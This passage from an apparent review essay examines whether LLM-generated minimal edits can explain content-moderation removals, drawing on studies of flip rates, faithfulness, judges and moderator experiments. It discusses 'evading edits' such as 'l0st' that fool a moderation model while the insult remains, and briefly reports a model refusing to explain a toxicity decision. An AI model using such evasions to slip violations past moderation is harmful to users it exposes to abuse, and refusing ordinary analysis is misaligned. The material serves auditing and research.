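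*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, by contrast, reports no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its edits. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The smallest model in that study has 27 billion parameters, so the study includes none of the tiny models that had the worst results in Kalyvas and colleagues' experiments. The three models in those experiments with more than 27 billion parameters all have flip rates between 82 and 96 percent, whatever the prompt or dataset.

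But model size can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B reached 82.4 percent on film reviews while its close relative Llama 3.3 70B reached only 10 to 25 percent on the tabular questions when asked for the smallest edit. The most likely reason is the difference in the data. A bad film review contains words like "dull", which almost any reader could replace with praise without knowing how a particular model weighs them. But knowing that a house has 6,500 square feet doesn't tell a reader whether a particular model will value it above or below $1.5 million.

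The two studies also measure smallness differently. Nobody can compute the true minimal edit to a film review, so Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, and they warn that this doesn't make the edits minimal in the strict sense. To illustrate their prompts, they show a model changing "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which keeps only four of the original eleven words. A smaller edit might have been enough, but their experiment could not have detected one. The 94 percent flip rate is therefore not proof that the largest Qwen model can find its boundary, since the tabular models also flipped their answers over 95 percent of the time when they were allowed to overshoot.

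*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that the data matter, because it tested the same three small models on two kinds of text. On excerpts from film reviews, 94 percent of Llama 3 8B's edits were valid. On the titles of official food recalls, which the model had to sort into six types of hazard, only 29 percent were. All three models could find the important word, but they often failed to replace it with one that indicated a different type of hazard. Llama would swap "salmonella" for "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, and the two Gemma models tended to put "salmonella" in bold. The prompt didn't name a target type, and the researchers suggest that naming one would help.

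A moderation model could make the same mistake by swapping one insult for another. A comment with a single slur is probably more like a film review, since the offending word is obvious and deleting it may be enough. A comment that scored just above the threshold is more like a house of 6,500 square feet. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), an early test of self-generated edits, also found that results depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that such explanations cannot be trusted in general.

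### Edits that look right to people

Kalyvas and colleagues tried to improve self-generated edits with a "rationale-guided" prompt. The model first lists the words that led to its decision, then changes only words from that list.

They judged the results by the share of a model's changes that fell inside passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct label. The rationale-guided prompt had the highest share in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it kept the text closest to the original, also in 15. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the share rose from 0.543 with the plain prompt to 0.598, and closeness rose from 0.780 to 0.887. However, the edits worked less often, with the flip rate falling from 94.0 to 82.9 percent.

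Results for the rationale-guided prompt were mixed, although Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it makes edits less faithful to the model's behaviour. It raised the flip rate above the plain prompt's in 11 of the 20 combinations, mostly for smaller models. It lowered the rate for the three largest Qwen models on both datasets. For the largest Llama model, it raised the rate on film reviews and barely changed it on sentence pairs. A third prompt, which kept the original decision in the conversation while the model wrote its edit, had the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20 combinations.

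Even so, a moderator shouldn't assume that an edit is valid because it seems sensible. Randl and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to quote the phrases behind their decisions. The quotations matched human annotations better than they matched measurements of the models' internal workings. The researchers suspect that models produce the explanation their training data make most probable, which would often match a person's.

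### Whether newer models know themselves better

The strongest models in the tabular experiments date from early 2025. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though on written explanations and not on edits. In a typical case, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would decide about a similar patient who differs in at most two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the predictor's accuracy, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

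gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

The gain was between 11 and 37 percent, depending on the model, so the explanations carry information about how a model will behave. To find out how much of the gain came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain hardly fell, going from 30.2 to 28.0 percent for the Claude 4.5 family, and the largest drop, for GPT-5, was 4.3 percentage points. Models seem to have a small advantage in explaining themselves, but most of the information in their explanations is what another capable model would have given about the same case.

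Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were bad enough that every predictor guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers edited the dilemma to swap the men and the women, it swerved, which revealed an influence of gender that the explanation had left out. Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for diabetes. This is a bad sign for moderation, which also involves value judgements about groups of people.

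*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is more pessimistic. It asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in to pushback or lie under pressure. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Frontier models showed no detectable improvement in knowledge specific to themselves. These results are compatible with the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found, since explaining a decision just made is easier than forecasting behaviour in general. Neither study asked for minimal edits, so newer models may still place such edits better than o3 did.

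Training might help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular change would alter their behaviour. The paper acknowledges that this ability isn't useful in itself, because anyone could make the change and run the model. It also cautions that any improvement may come from imitating the stronger model that produced the training data. *Strangers to Themselves* found that training a model on its own record can teach it to make narrow predictions about itself, but also changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Teaching a moderation model to explain its removals could therefore change which posts it removes.

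### What a platform can tell the poster

If a platform sent posters self-generated edits without checking them, and those edits worked as often as the smallest edits did on the income question, about 64 of every 100 posters would be told something false about what would have saved their post. Some would repost the suggested version and have it removed again, perhaps with a second penalty. Asking the model for any edit that would save the post, rather than the smallest one, would make most of the statements true, but it would push posters to cut far more of what they wanted to say than necessary.

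Checking the edits is cheap by comparison. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, recommend asking the model for several edits with its randomness turned up and keeping those that pass a rerun. In their experiments this was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each word contributed to a decision. They also provide a formula for estimating the number of attempts needed. A simple version assumes that each attempt works independently with probability p, so the chance of at least one valid edit in n attempts is

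1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, it would take 19 of them to have a 95 percent chance of at least one valid edit at a flip rate of 15 percent, and six at 40 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because all of them may fail on a post that is hateful throughout. A valid edit still needs a clean-up step to undo needless changes.

A model's predictions vary from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, points out that they can also get worse when someone asks the model for an explanation. A platform should therefore get the decision first, ask for the edit afterwards, and leave out the request for an explanation when it reruns the model on the edited text.

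A model may refuse to explain its decision about a hateful post, a problem that film reviews and house prices don't raise. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), which studies written reasons for toxicity decisions, includes a case in which researchers asked a small Llama model whether a sentence condoning the harassment of women was toxic, and why. The model replied that it could not generate toxic text. A request for a minimal edit seems even more likely to trigger such a refusal, because the model would have to repeat most of the hateful post.

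A platform should not present an untested edit written by the model as the reason for a removal. If the edited post passes when rerun, the platform can truthfully tell the poster "we tested this version and our system allowed it", whether or not the model can explain its own decision. If the model refuses to write an edit or none of its edits pass, the notice can cite the rule and leave the edit out.

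## Edits that change the decision without changing the violation

An edited post can pass when the moderation model is rerun and still break the rule. If the model doesn't recognise the misspelling in "You people ruin every thread, get l0st", the edit is a valid counterfactual even though the insult remains.

Someone has to read the edited post against the policy to find out whether it still breaks the written rule. The table gives a version of the example comment for each combination of answers. In this example, the policy forbids insults and the model was right to remove the original comment. The model's decisions are invented.

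| | The edited post obeys the rule | The edited post still breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model now allows it | "These arguments ruin every thread" (a *complying edit*) | "You people ruin every thread, get l0st" (an *evading edit*) |
| The model still removes it | "Pop-up ads ruin every thread, get lost" | "You folks ruin every thread, get lost" |

An edit that makes the post comply with the rule gives the poster a wording that should pass both human and automated review. It also shows an auditor that the model's decisions match the rule on both versions, which is mild evidence that the model follows the rule here.

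An honest poster learns only a spelling trick from an edit that evades the model without removing the violation, and a human moderator may remove the repost as soon as they see it. A dishonest poster would find the edit more useful. It is also useful to an auditor because it reveals a specific violation that the model misses, an error that engineers can fix.

The comment about pop-up ads insults nobody, yet the model removes it, apparently because of "get lost". An editing program would discard this version as a failed edit, and the poster would never see it. An auditor should keep it, since it shows that the model doesn't account for whom the words are aimed at. The "you folks" version is the least informative of the four. The poster can't use it, and the auditor learns only that replacing "people" with "folks" didn't change the decision.

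A search for the smallest edit will tend to find evading edits. "L0st" changes one word, while "These arguments ruin every thread" changes four. The formula for a minimal edit refers to the model's decision D and the distance d, but not to the rule. To search for a complying edit, one has to add the rule as a condition. If V(x′) is 1 when the edited post breaks the rule and 0 when it doesn't, the smallest complying edit is

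x_c = argmin d(x, x′) subject to D(x′) = "allow" and V(x′) = 0

The smallest edit that changes the decision D without changing the violation V can never be smaller than the minimal edit that changes D, because it has to meet an extra condition. Finding it also takes much more work, since a program can compute D by running the model, but judging V requires a human reader or another model as a substitute.

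Moderators sometimes disagree on the value of V. Deleting "get lost" leaves "You people ruin every thread", which some moderators would call an insult and others a complaint. A platform could ask several moderators and record how they split, since forcing the edit into one column would hide the disagreement.

### When the removal was the mistake

Suppose the model removes "My landlord told me to get lost" but would have allowed "My landlord told me to leave". Neither version breaks the rule, so the poster had nothing to correct, and calling the change a complying edit would be misleading. To get the post back, they would have to give up words that the policy permits.

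Such edits can be offensive in themselves. Younus's *AI and Content Moderation for Online Hate Speech* describes how models learn to penalise particular terms, which can silence marginalised groups, and gives an example involving the word "black". The minimal edit to such a post might be to delete "black". This would describe the model accurately, but people who followed it as advice would have to stop mentioning their race.

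The edit can still reveal an error. If two posts have the same status under the rule and the model treats them differently, it must be wrong about one of them. But the edit alone can't show whether the posts have the same status. Deleting "black" might also stop the model from flagging a post that really was a racist insult, so someone has to judge the original post independently.

When a platform sends a removal notice, it usually doesn't know whether the removal was a mistake. The notice should therefore avoid wording such as "you should have written" and offer an appeal next to the tested version. If a reviewer finds that the original was allowed, the platform should restore it unchanged and pass the edit to the engineers.

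### The link to adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues saw adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, as counterfactuals. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, likewise hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. In their view, counterfactual explanations are explanatory because the features they alter mean something to people, unlike those altered in adversarial examples.

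Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees and defines the two separately. A counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different result, like a minimal edit. An adversarial input only has to lie within some chosen distance ε of x, but the model's result for it has to be wrong as well as different:

d(x, x′) < ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) ≠ the true label of x′

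Freiesleben shows that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different by imagining a classifier that never makes a mistake. Each input still has a closest input that the classifier labels differently, but there are no adversarial examples. Likewise, if a moderation model applied its policy perfectly, its removed posts would still have minimal edits, but none of those edits would let a violating post through. Freiesleben's other example is a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has, which is the same sort of trick as writing "l0st" for "lost".

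Under these definitions, an evading edit that is close enough to the original is an adversarial example, but a complying edit is not. Freiesleben notes that some inputs have no true label, for instance because experts disagree. Such inputs, which could include disputed posts, can't count as adversarial.

The two do come out of the same calculation, as Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, show for models that are linear, at least near the input. Suppose a model computes a raw score g(x) = w·x + b and removes a post when the score is above 0. The smallest change that brings the score down to 0 is

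δ = −g(x) · w / ‖w‖²

DeepFool, a method for attacking classifiers, takes exactly this step. Wachter and colleagues' method for finding explanations gives the same answer with the right trade-off between distance and score.

For example, a moderation model might use only two features, the strength of the insult, with a weight of 3, and the amount of text in capitals, with a weight of 4. A post has a raw score of 5. Since ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25, the smallest change that brings the score to zero lowers the insult by 0.6 and the capitals by 0.8, which reduces the score by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Most of the edit goes into the capitals, which the policy doesn't mention, because the model gives them more weight. If the weights are bad, the edit will be bad advice, even though it describes the model correctly.

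Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on records of people's incomes and of criminal defendants, ranking the features by how much each method changed them. Between explanation methods and attack methods of the same type, the average rank correlations were 0.90 or higher, where 1 means identical rankings. These figures don't carry over to posts, which are not rows of numbers, or to editors that are language models and don't calculate gradients. A language model may well use natural wording rather than "l0st", but a program that accepts any version that passes can still return an evading edit.

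Some edits change the decision only because of a quirk in the model. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual "justified" if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the model's decision stays the same along the whole path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where no such example supports the model's decision.

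Laugel and colleagues searched for such pockets in small tabular datasets, including house prices and criminal reoffending. Depending on the dataset and model, between 29 and 81 percent of the cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. On average, though, only 0.05 to 26.6 percent of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. They then ran three explanation methods on the riskier cases, and on the worst dataset two of the methods returned justified counterfactuals only 63 percent of the time.

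For a moderation model, this test would look for a chain of small edits from the edited post to a training post that is actually acceptable, with the model allowing every version in between. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the edited post complies with the policy. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples also count as justified. The test can filter out some anomalous results, but a person still has to read the edited post to judge whether it complies.

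### Do machine edits remove the hate?

The best evidence comes from researchers who edit hateful posts for a different purpose, to train better detectors. They change each post as little as possible to make it acceptable, then add both versions to the training data so that the detector learns what makes the difference. These edits are meant to change the true label. This makes the editor's job easier than in a search for valid edits, because the editor is told to remove the hate and isn't rewarded for merely getting past a model.

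*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with edits by the language models ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5), Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. The table gives averages for sexist posts and then for hate speech.

| Editor | Word-level edit distance | Similarity in meaning to the original |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.42 / 6.68 | 0.81 / 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.64 / 14.5 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
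| Flan-T5 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.71 / 1.67 | 0.90 / 0.89 |

Two of the researchers then labelled 100 edits from each model for each task without seeing the originals. Overall, 57 percent of the machine edits for sexism and 70 percent for hate speech had not changed the true label. ChatGPT did much better than the other models, failing to change the label in 14 percent of cases for sexism and 42 percent for hate speech, so Flan-T5 and Polyjuice together failed about four times in five. For example, Flan-T5 changed "more willing" to "less willing" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which replaces one stereotype with another.

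The two models that made small edits usually left the violation in place, while ChatGPT mostly removed it by rewriting more of the post. In its version of "I do not like female engineering teachers", the writer has no preference for female or male ones, which removes the sexism but also changes the poster's opinion. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* compared several language models and found that their edits were fluent but often larger than necessary, and that the models were weak at changing the true label of hate speech.

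The 42 percent figure covers hate-speech edits in both directions, some meant to make a hateful post acceptable and others meant to make an acceptable post hateful, so it is not the share of edits that left hate in place. ChatGPT sometimes refused to write hateful text, and it may also have written watered-down versions that counted as failures. The sexism edits ran only from sexist to acceptable, so their 14 percent figure is more relevant to moderation. With a sample of 100, the true rate could be between about 8 and 22 percent. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-3.5 and probably fail less often.

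Sen and colleagues also trained detectors on the edits and tested them on posts from other sources. Their best hate speech detector was trained on human edits, and the one trained on ChatGPT's edits came close. In experiments by Younus, M. Atif Qureshi and Simon Caton, however, a mixture of edits by Polyjuice and ChatGPT could train better detectors than human edits did.

The direction of the edits probably explains part of this. Younus and colleagues had the models only turn hateful posts into acceptable ones, which avoided the reverse task that ChatGPT tended to refuse. When Sen and colleagues worked in that direction, on sexism, their best detector also came from a mixture, in their case of human and machine edits. Their human edits had another advantage, because earlier researchers had checked them and thrown out the bad ones, which nobody had done for the machine edits.

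The two groups also differ on what makes a good edit. Younus argues that human editors often leave some of the offence in. *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* (digitalpolicy.ie, 2024), which summarises the group's paper, makes the same criticism of minimal edits in general. Whether leftover offence matters depends on the rule. An edit that turns a racist insult into an ordinary one complies with a ban on hate speech, but not with a ban on insults.

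*Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy* (Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces GENES, a newer method that tries to control the trade-off between changing the label and keeping the meaning. GENES uses gradients to steer the text towards the desired label and rejects any version whose similarity to the original falls below a set minimum. Detectors trained with its edits had the best scores on two of three test sets, and in some cases beat those trained on edits by GPT-4o-mini. GENES used Flan-T5-Large, the same model that did badly for Sen and colleagues, so the search procedure matters as well as the model.

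These training results don't show whether a poster can rely on a particular edit. A detector can learn from thousands of examples even if some are mislabeled, but a poster receives only one edit, which may still break the rule. Sen and colleagues' hand check is therefore more informative for posters than any of the detector scores. The same check is missing for valid edits, so we don't know how many edited posts that get past a moderation model still break the rule.

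### Using a model to screen the edits

No platform can have people read every edit, so the obvious substitute is another language model acting as a judge. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested how well such judges notice a small change in meaning. He took 80 passages of general and scientific prose and made one change in each, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether each new passage preserved the original meaning, and the correct answer was always no.

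Each judge saw the change under three conditions. In the first, the rest of the passage stayed as it was. In the second, a model had reworded everything except the sentence with the change. In the third, the judge saw the same reworded passage with a checklist of things to compare, including negation, frequency and certainty. The table shows the share of usable answers in which each judge wrongly approved the altered passage.

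| Judge | Change alone | Change within a broader rewrite | Same rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Rewording the surrounding text made every judge perform worse. Sometimes a judge identified the change but still approved it. For example, DeepSeek passed one rewrite while describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The checklist helped a great deal but slightly increased wrong rejections. GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading was new when it used the checklist, compared with 4 of 78 without it.

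Kaliutau had 24 of the rewrites reviewed, and 20 appeared to contain some further change in meaning. The increase in approvals therefore can't be attributed to the new wording alone. However, extra changes should have made the passages easier to reject.

A judge that screens edits to posts has to check that the violation is gone and that the rest of the message has survived. Kaliutau's results bear directly on the second check. If a rewrite turns "some of you ruin every thread" into "all of you ruin every thread", a judge may well miss it when the other sentences have changed too. The results also suggest that a judge might miss a remaining violation if an evading edit keeps one hateful sentence and polishes everything around it. Kaliutau didn't test hateful posts, so this is a guess, but platforms could easily check it.

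How well screening works depends on the judge's error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 valid edits are evading edits and the judge wrongly rejects a tenth of the 800 complying ones, leaving 720. If it misses evading edits as often as Gemma missed changes in the rewrites, about 158 get through, and 18 percent of the edits that posters see still break the rule, compared with 20 percent without screening. At Gemma's error rate with the checklist, the share would fall to about 6 percent.

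The choice of judge matters too. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues found that judges agreed best with people when they came from a different model family than the editor and hadn't been trained specifically on the dataset. Models that classified ordinary texts well weren't necessarily good judges of edits. With sentence pairs, people agreed that every edit had changed the true label, but the judges missed between 14 and 62 percent of the changes. With film reviews, the judges mostly reported more successful edits than people did. A platform therefore can't correct its judge by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

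An audit can, however, copy Kaliutau's method. Moderators could plant known evasions among the real edits and count how many the judge approves. The judge should get a checklist based on the rule, for example whether the post still addresses a person and whether it still demeans them. Small edits are easier to screen than broad rewrites, so it makes sense to undo needless changes before the post goes to the judge.

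### What the edit leaves out

Even a complying edit can fail when someone posts it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that such explanations depend on easily overlooked assumptions, including that a person can change the listed features while everything else stays the same. They imagine an applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured a loan. She finds a better-paid job, but the bank rejects her again because she has only just started it and the decision also depends on length of employment, which the explanation omitted.

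Barocas and colleagues write about credit, but a moderation model may also use information that the poster can't see or control. The same words can be an insult in one thread and a joke in another. A reclaimed slur may be acceptable from a member of the group it targets but abusive from anyone else. In the "cowardly bot" case, the decision depended on who had reported the comment. Account history is a particular problem because the removal itself may be added to it. By the time the poster tries the suggested version, the account may have one more violation than it had during the test.

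The other assumptions cause trouble too:

- Distance may not reflect what a change costs the person. Replacing one word is a small edit by any count, but the word might be the name of the poster's own ethnic group.
- A change that helps with this decision may do harm elsewhere. Someone documenting harassment could get a post through by deleting the slur they were quoting, and lose the evidence.
- The model may not respond steadily. A poster who goes further than the suggested edit might expect to be even safer, but a longer and more polite version could score higher.
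- The model may change between the explanation and the next attempt.

Barocas and colleagues also warn that whoever selects the explanation gains power. If several edits would have saved the example comment, a platform could show the deletion of "get lost", which makes the model look sensible, and omit the edit replacing "people" with "trolls", which suggests that the model misinterprets "people".

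The best reply to this objection draws on Wachter and colleagues' point that a counterfactual explanation requires no knowledge of causes in the world, because it describes only what the decision-maker believes. On this view, an edit correctly describes how the model would have treated a different text in the same circumstances, but doesn't predict how a later attempt would fare in other circumstances. The objection therefore counts against using the edit as advice, but much less against using it to understand or contest the decision.

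A platform could also leave the comment unchanged and vary the hidden inputs, rerunning the model with an empty account history, without the user reports, or with the previous ten comments added. If the comment passes with an empty account history, that is also a counterfactual explanation, and probably more useful for an appeal than any change of wording. Finding it requires access to everything the model receives, so an outside auditor who can submit only text would miss it.

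The reply helps the poster only if the platform says what it held constant or agrees to honor the result. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. A platform could make the same promise for a complying edit, perhaps for a limited time and in the same thread. It could hardly do so for an evading edit, because it would be promising to leave up a post that breaks its own rules. The platform therefore has to check edits against the rule before making such promises.

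## What moderators and posters do with such explanations

A minimal edit can describe the model correctly and still be useless. It helps moderators only if they make faster or better decisions, and posters only if they do more than give up or disguise the offending word. In the most direct test with people in a moderator's role, edits performed poorly, though the statistical evidence is weak. For posters, the closest evidence comes from large Twitter and Reddit studies of warnings, rule reminders and removal messages, but none of these studies tested minimal edits.

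### A test on twelve tweets

In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) had 283 US crowdworkers stand in for moderators. Each read the same 12 tweets about Covid-19, all of which a classifier had labelled as hate against Asian people, and judged whether the classifier was right. According to the dataset's labels, it was right about six. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, a saliency map, or an edited version of each tweet with the changed words highlighted. One edit substituted "corona virus" for a name that blamed China, with a note that this would change the classifier's prediction.

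The researchers wrote the edits by hand because Polyjuice's versions distorted the tweets or made no sense, and ChatGPT's strayed too far from the originals. They wrote two edits for each tweet, ran both through the classifier and used the one that changed its decision, or the smaller one if both did. They dropped a thirteenth tweet because neither edit changed the decision. Every edit participants saw was therefore valid, and probably better than what an automated editor would have produced at the time.

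Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy, time spent on the 12 tweets, and three subjective outcomes: discomfort, "stereotype activation" and how demanding the work felt. For discomfort, participants rated six negative feelings from 1 to 5 before and after the task, and the score was the change in their total. For stereotype activation, participants rated their agreement with three negative statements about Asian countries or the Chinese government, also before and after.

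The table shows the main significant differences. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | Groups compared | Averages | p-value | Reported d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Saliency map / edit | 47.6% / 46.5% | 0.022 | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.63) |
| Discomfort | Saliency map / no explanation | 1.70 / 3.42 | 0.033 | −0.31 (−0.59 to −0.04) |
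| Stereotype activation | Edit / no explanation | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.34 (0.06 to 0.59) |
| Discomfort with an edit | Asian / non-Asian participants | 4.11 / 1.74 | 0.045 | 0.43 (0.05 to 0.80) |
| Time with an edit | Non-Asian / Asian participants | 349 s / 257 s | 0.012 | 0.54 (0.15 to 0.94) |

Overall, the edits didn't make participants feel worse than having no explanation did. The averages for Asian and non-Asian participants imply an overall discomfort score of about 2.9 with an edit, between the scores for the other two conditions. The added discomfort was among Asian participants, who also felt worse with an edit than Asian participants did with a saliency map (p = 0.035). Non-Asian participants felt about the same with an edit as with a saliency map.

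Asian participants also worked faster with the edits, taking about 21 seconds per tweet compared with 29. Nguyen and colleagues warn that, to save money, a platform could send hateful posts to moderators from the group under attack because they decide quickly, and leave them to bear the distress.

Nguyen and colleagues offer an evading edit as a possible explanation for the rise in stereotype activation. One tweet insulted Chinese people as cowards and ended with a hashtag blaming China for the virus. Deleting only the hashtag changed the classifier's decision, even though the insult remained. The researchers suggest that when participants learn that an AI system has classified such a text as harmless, they may start to find its content acceptable. If so, a platform could prevent some of the harm by checking edits against the rule before moderators see them. But participants rated the statements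 only at the beginning and the end, so the ratings can't show whether this edit caused the increase.

### Problems with the statistics

None of these results remains significant after a standard correction for testing several measures. With five measures, the Bonferroni correction lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and the smallest p-value in the table is 0.012. Even this correction is lenient, because each measure allows three comparisons between conditions and several more between Asian and non-Asian participants. Nguyen and colleagues make no such correction in the main text or the appendix.

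The accuracy result has a further problem, because the effect size doesn't match the averages. The standard deviations are about 0.104 and 0.109, so the averages imply

d = (0.4759 − 0.4651) / 0.106 ≈ 0.10

and not 0.34. With groups of this size, an effect of 0.10 would have a p-value of about 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference at all. The other four effect sizes do match their averages. The likeliest explanation is a misprint in one of the two averages, but the appendix gives no corrected figures. For d to be 0.34, the gap would have to be about 3.6 percentage points, or less than half a tweet out of 12.

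Average accuracy in both groups was also below the 50 percent that a participant would have scored by calling every tweet hateful. One reason is that the researchers had chosen the tweets about which the classifier was least confident. The scoring may also have lowered accuracy. Participants could answer that a tweet was hateful but not anti-Asian, and the researchers counted this as a judgement of hate, although the dataset's labels covered only anti-Asian hate. Someone who correctly recognised a different kind of abuse could therefore be marked wrong.

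The measure of stereotype activation counts increases in agreement but ignores decreases. For three statements with ratings S before and S′ after, it is

activation = ⅓ · Σ max(0, S′ − S)

A participant who moves up one point on one statement and down one point on another scores 0.33, even though the total hasn't changed. Careless or tired answers therefore raise the score, and an explanation that only tires people could look like one that spreads prejudice. Two of the three statements are about the Chinese Communist Party, so agreement with them may also reflect a political opinion.

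Nguyen and colleagues also compare pairs of similar participants, and conclude that edits affect similar people less evenly than saliency maps do. Some of these tests use the 4,000 "most similar" pairs, but the 93 people who saw edits form only 4,278 pairs, so the tests include nearly every possible pair. The same person also appears in dozens of pairs, so a t-test that treats the pairs as independent will produce significant results too easily.

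The study is a good reason to test edits on moderators from targeted groups before introducing them, but it's too weak to justify ranking edits below saliency maps. It also used crowdworkers, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may react differently. They cite one study of professionals, by Yaniv Yacoby and colleagues, in which judges used a risk assessment for criminal defendants. The counterfactuals confused the judges at first, and the judges later ignored them and looked at the actual defendant's features.

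### Professional moderators

Snapchat's moderators also paid little attention to explanations that weren't specific to the post. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 of them judge 2,400 posts each, mostly hateful ones from a public dataset. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third had a generic one (the text of the rule the post supposedly broke), and a third had a structured one, which marked the relevant words and labelled their role. For "You people ruin every thread, get lost", a structured explanation might mark "you people" as the target and "get lost" as the insult.

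Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Structured explanations saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.32 seconds (p < 0.001). Over 1,000 posts, this saves 22 minutes out of five hours. Generic explanations changed the time by 0.02 seconds, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Neither kind significantly affected accuracy.

The effect varied widely between moderators. With structured explanations, nine of the 25 became significantly faster, 13 didn't change and three became slower. The three who became slower had all seen the structured explanations in their first batch, when the unfamiliar posts may have slowed everyone down. In a survey afterwards, 84 percent preferred the structured kind. Twelve percent had ignored generic explanations completely, and another 80 percent had looked at them only when in doubt.

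Calabrese and colleagues took these explanations from human annotations because the best available model scored only 53 percent on a combined measure of missed and false labels. They deliberately added errors, so that 10 percent of the posts broke no rule and another 10 percent had a wrong explanation. Some moderators noticed the errors and complained. The saving of 7.4 percent therefore applies to explanations that are right 80 percent of the time, which may be easier to achieve with today's models.

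A minimal edit falls between the two kinds. Like a structured explanation, it identifies particular words in the post, but it doesn't show how those words relate to the rule. It also gives the moderator a second text to read. A platform could avoid the extra reading by marking the changed words in the original post and showing the edited version only on request. Nobody seems to have tried this with professional moderators.

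An edit would help little with the cases that moderators find hardest. Calabrese and colleagues asked moderators what usually left them unsure, and the moderators named slang, unknown words and symbols, and missing cultural context. Telling moderators that a post would pass without a certain slang word doesn't help them if they don't know what the word means.

Faster decisions can also involve worse judgement. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI assistance for people who report illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. One version used "evaluative AI", which generally presents evidence for and against the possible answers instead of recommending one. This version helped people choose the correct legal provision when the AI was wrong, but slowed them down when the AI was right. It didn't reliably improve the reasons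 people wrote for their reports.

The study suggests using this kind of help selectively. If most moderators consult an explanation only when in doubt, a platform might likewise offer edits only for posts near the decision boundary. The display could also include an edit that should matter under the rule but didn't affect the decision, to reduce the risk of moderators simply agreeing with the model.

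### Warnings before a post goes up

Posters may not want the smallest edit. In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowdworkers chose between counterfactual explanations and preferred the closest one in only 63.81 percent of cases. The researchers used a further study, in which 41 people considered realistic credit applications, to build a model of individual preferences that predicted people's choices with 84.37 percent accuracy. That study was about credit rather than the wording of posts, but posters probably also differ in which words they would be willing to give up.

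*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week experiment that Twitter ran in early 2021 with 219,052 users who had tried to post an offensive reply in English. Half of them saw a prompt before the reply went out. It displayed their text and asked whether they wanted to review it, with buttons to post, edit or delete. It did not mark the offending words or suggest replacements.

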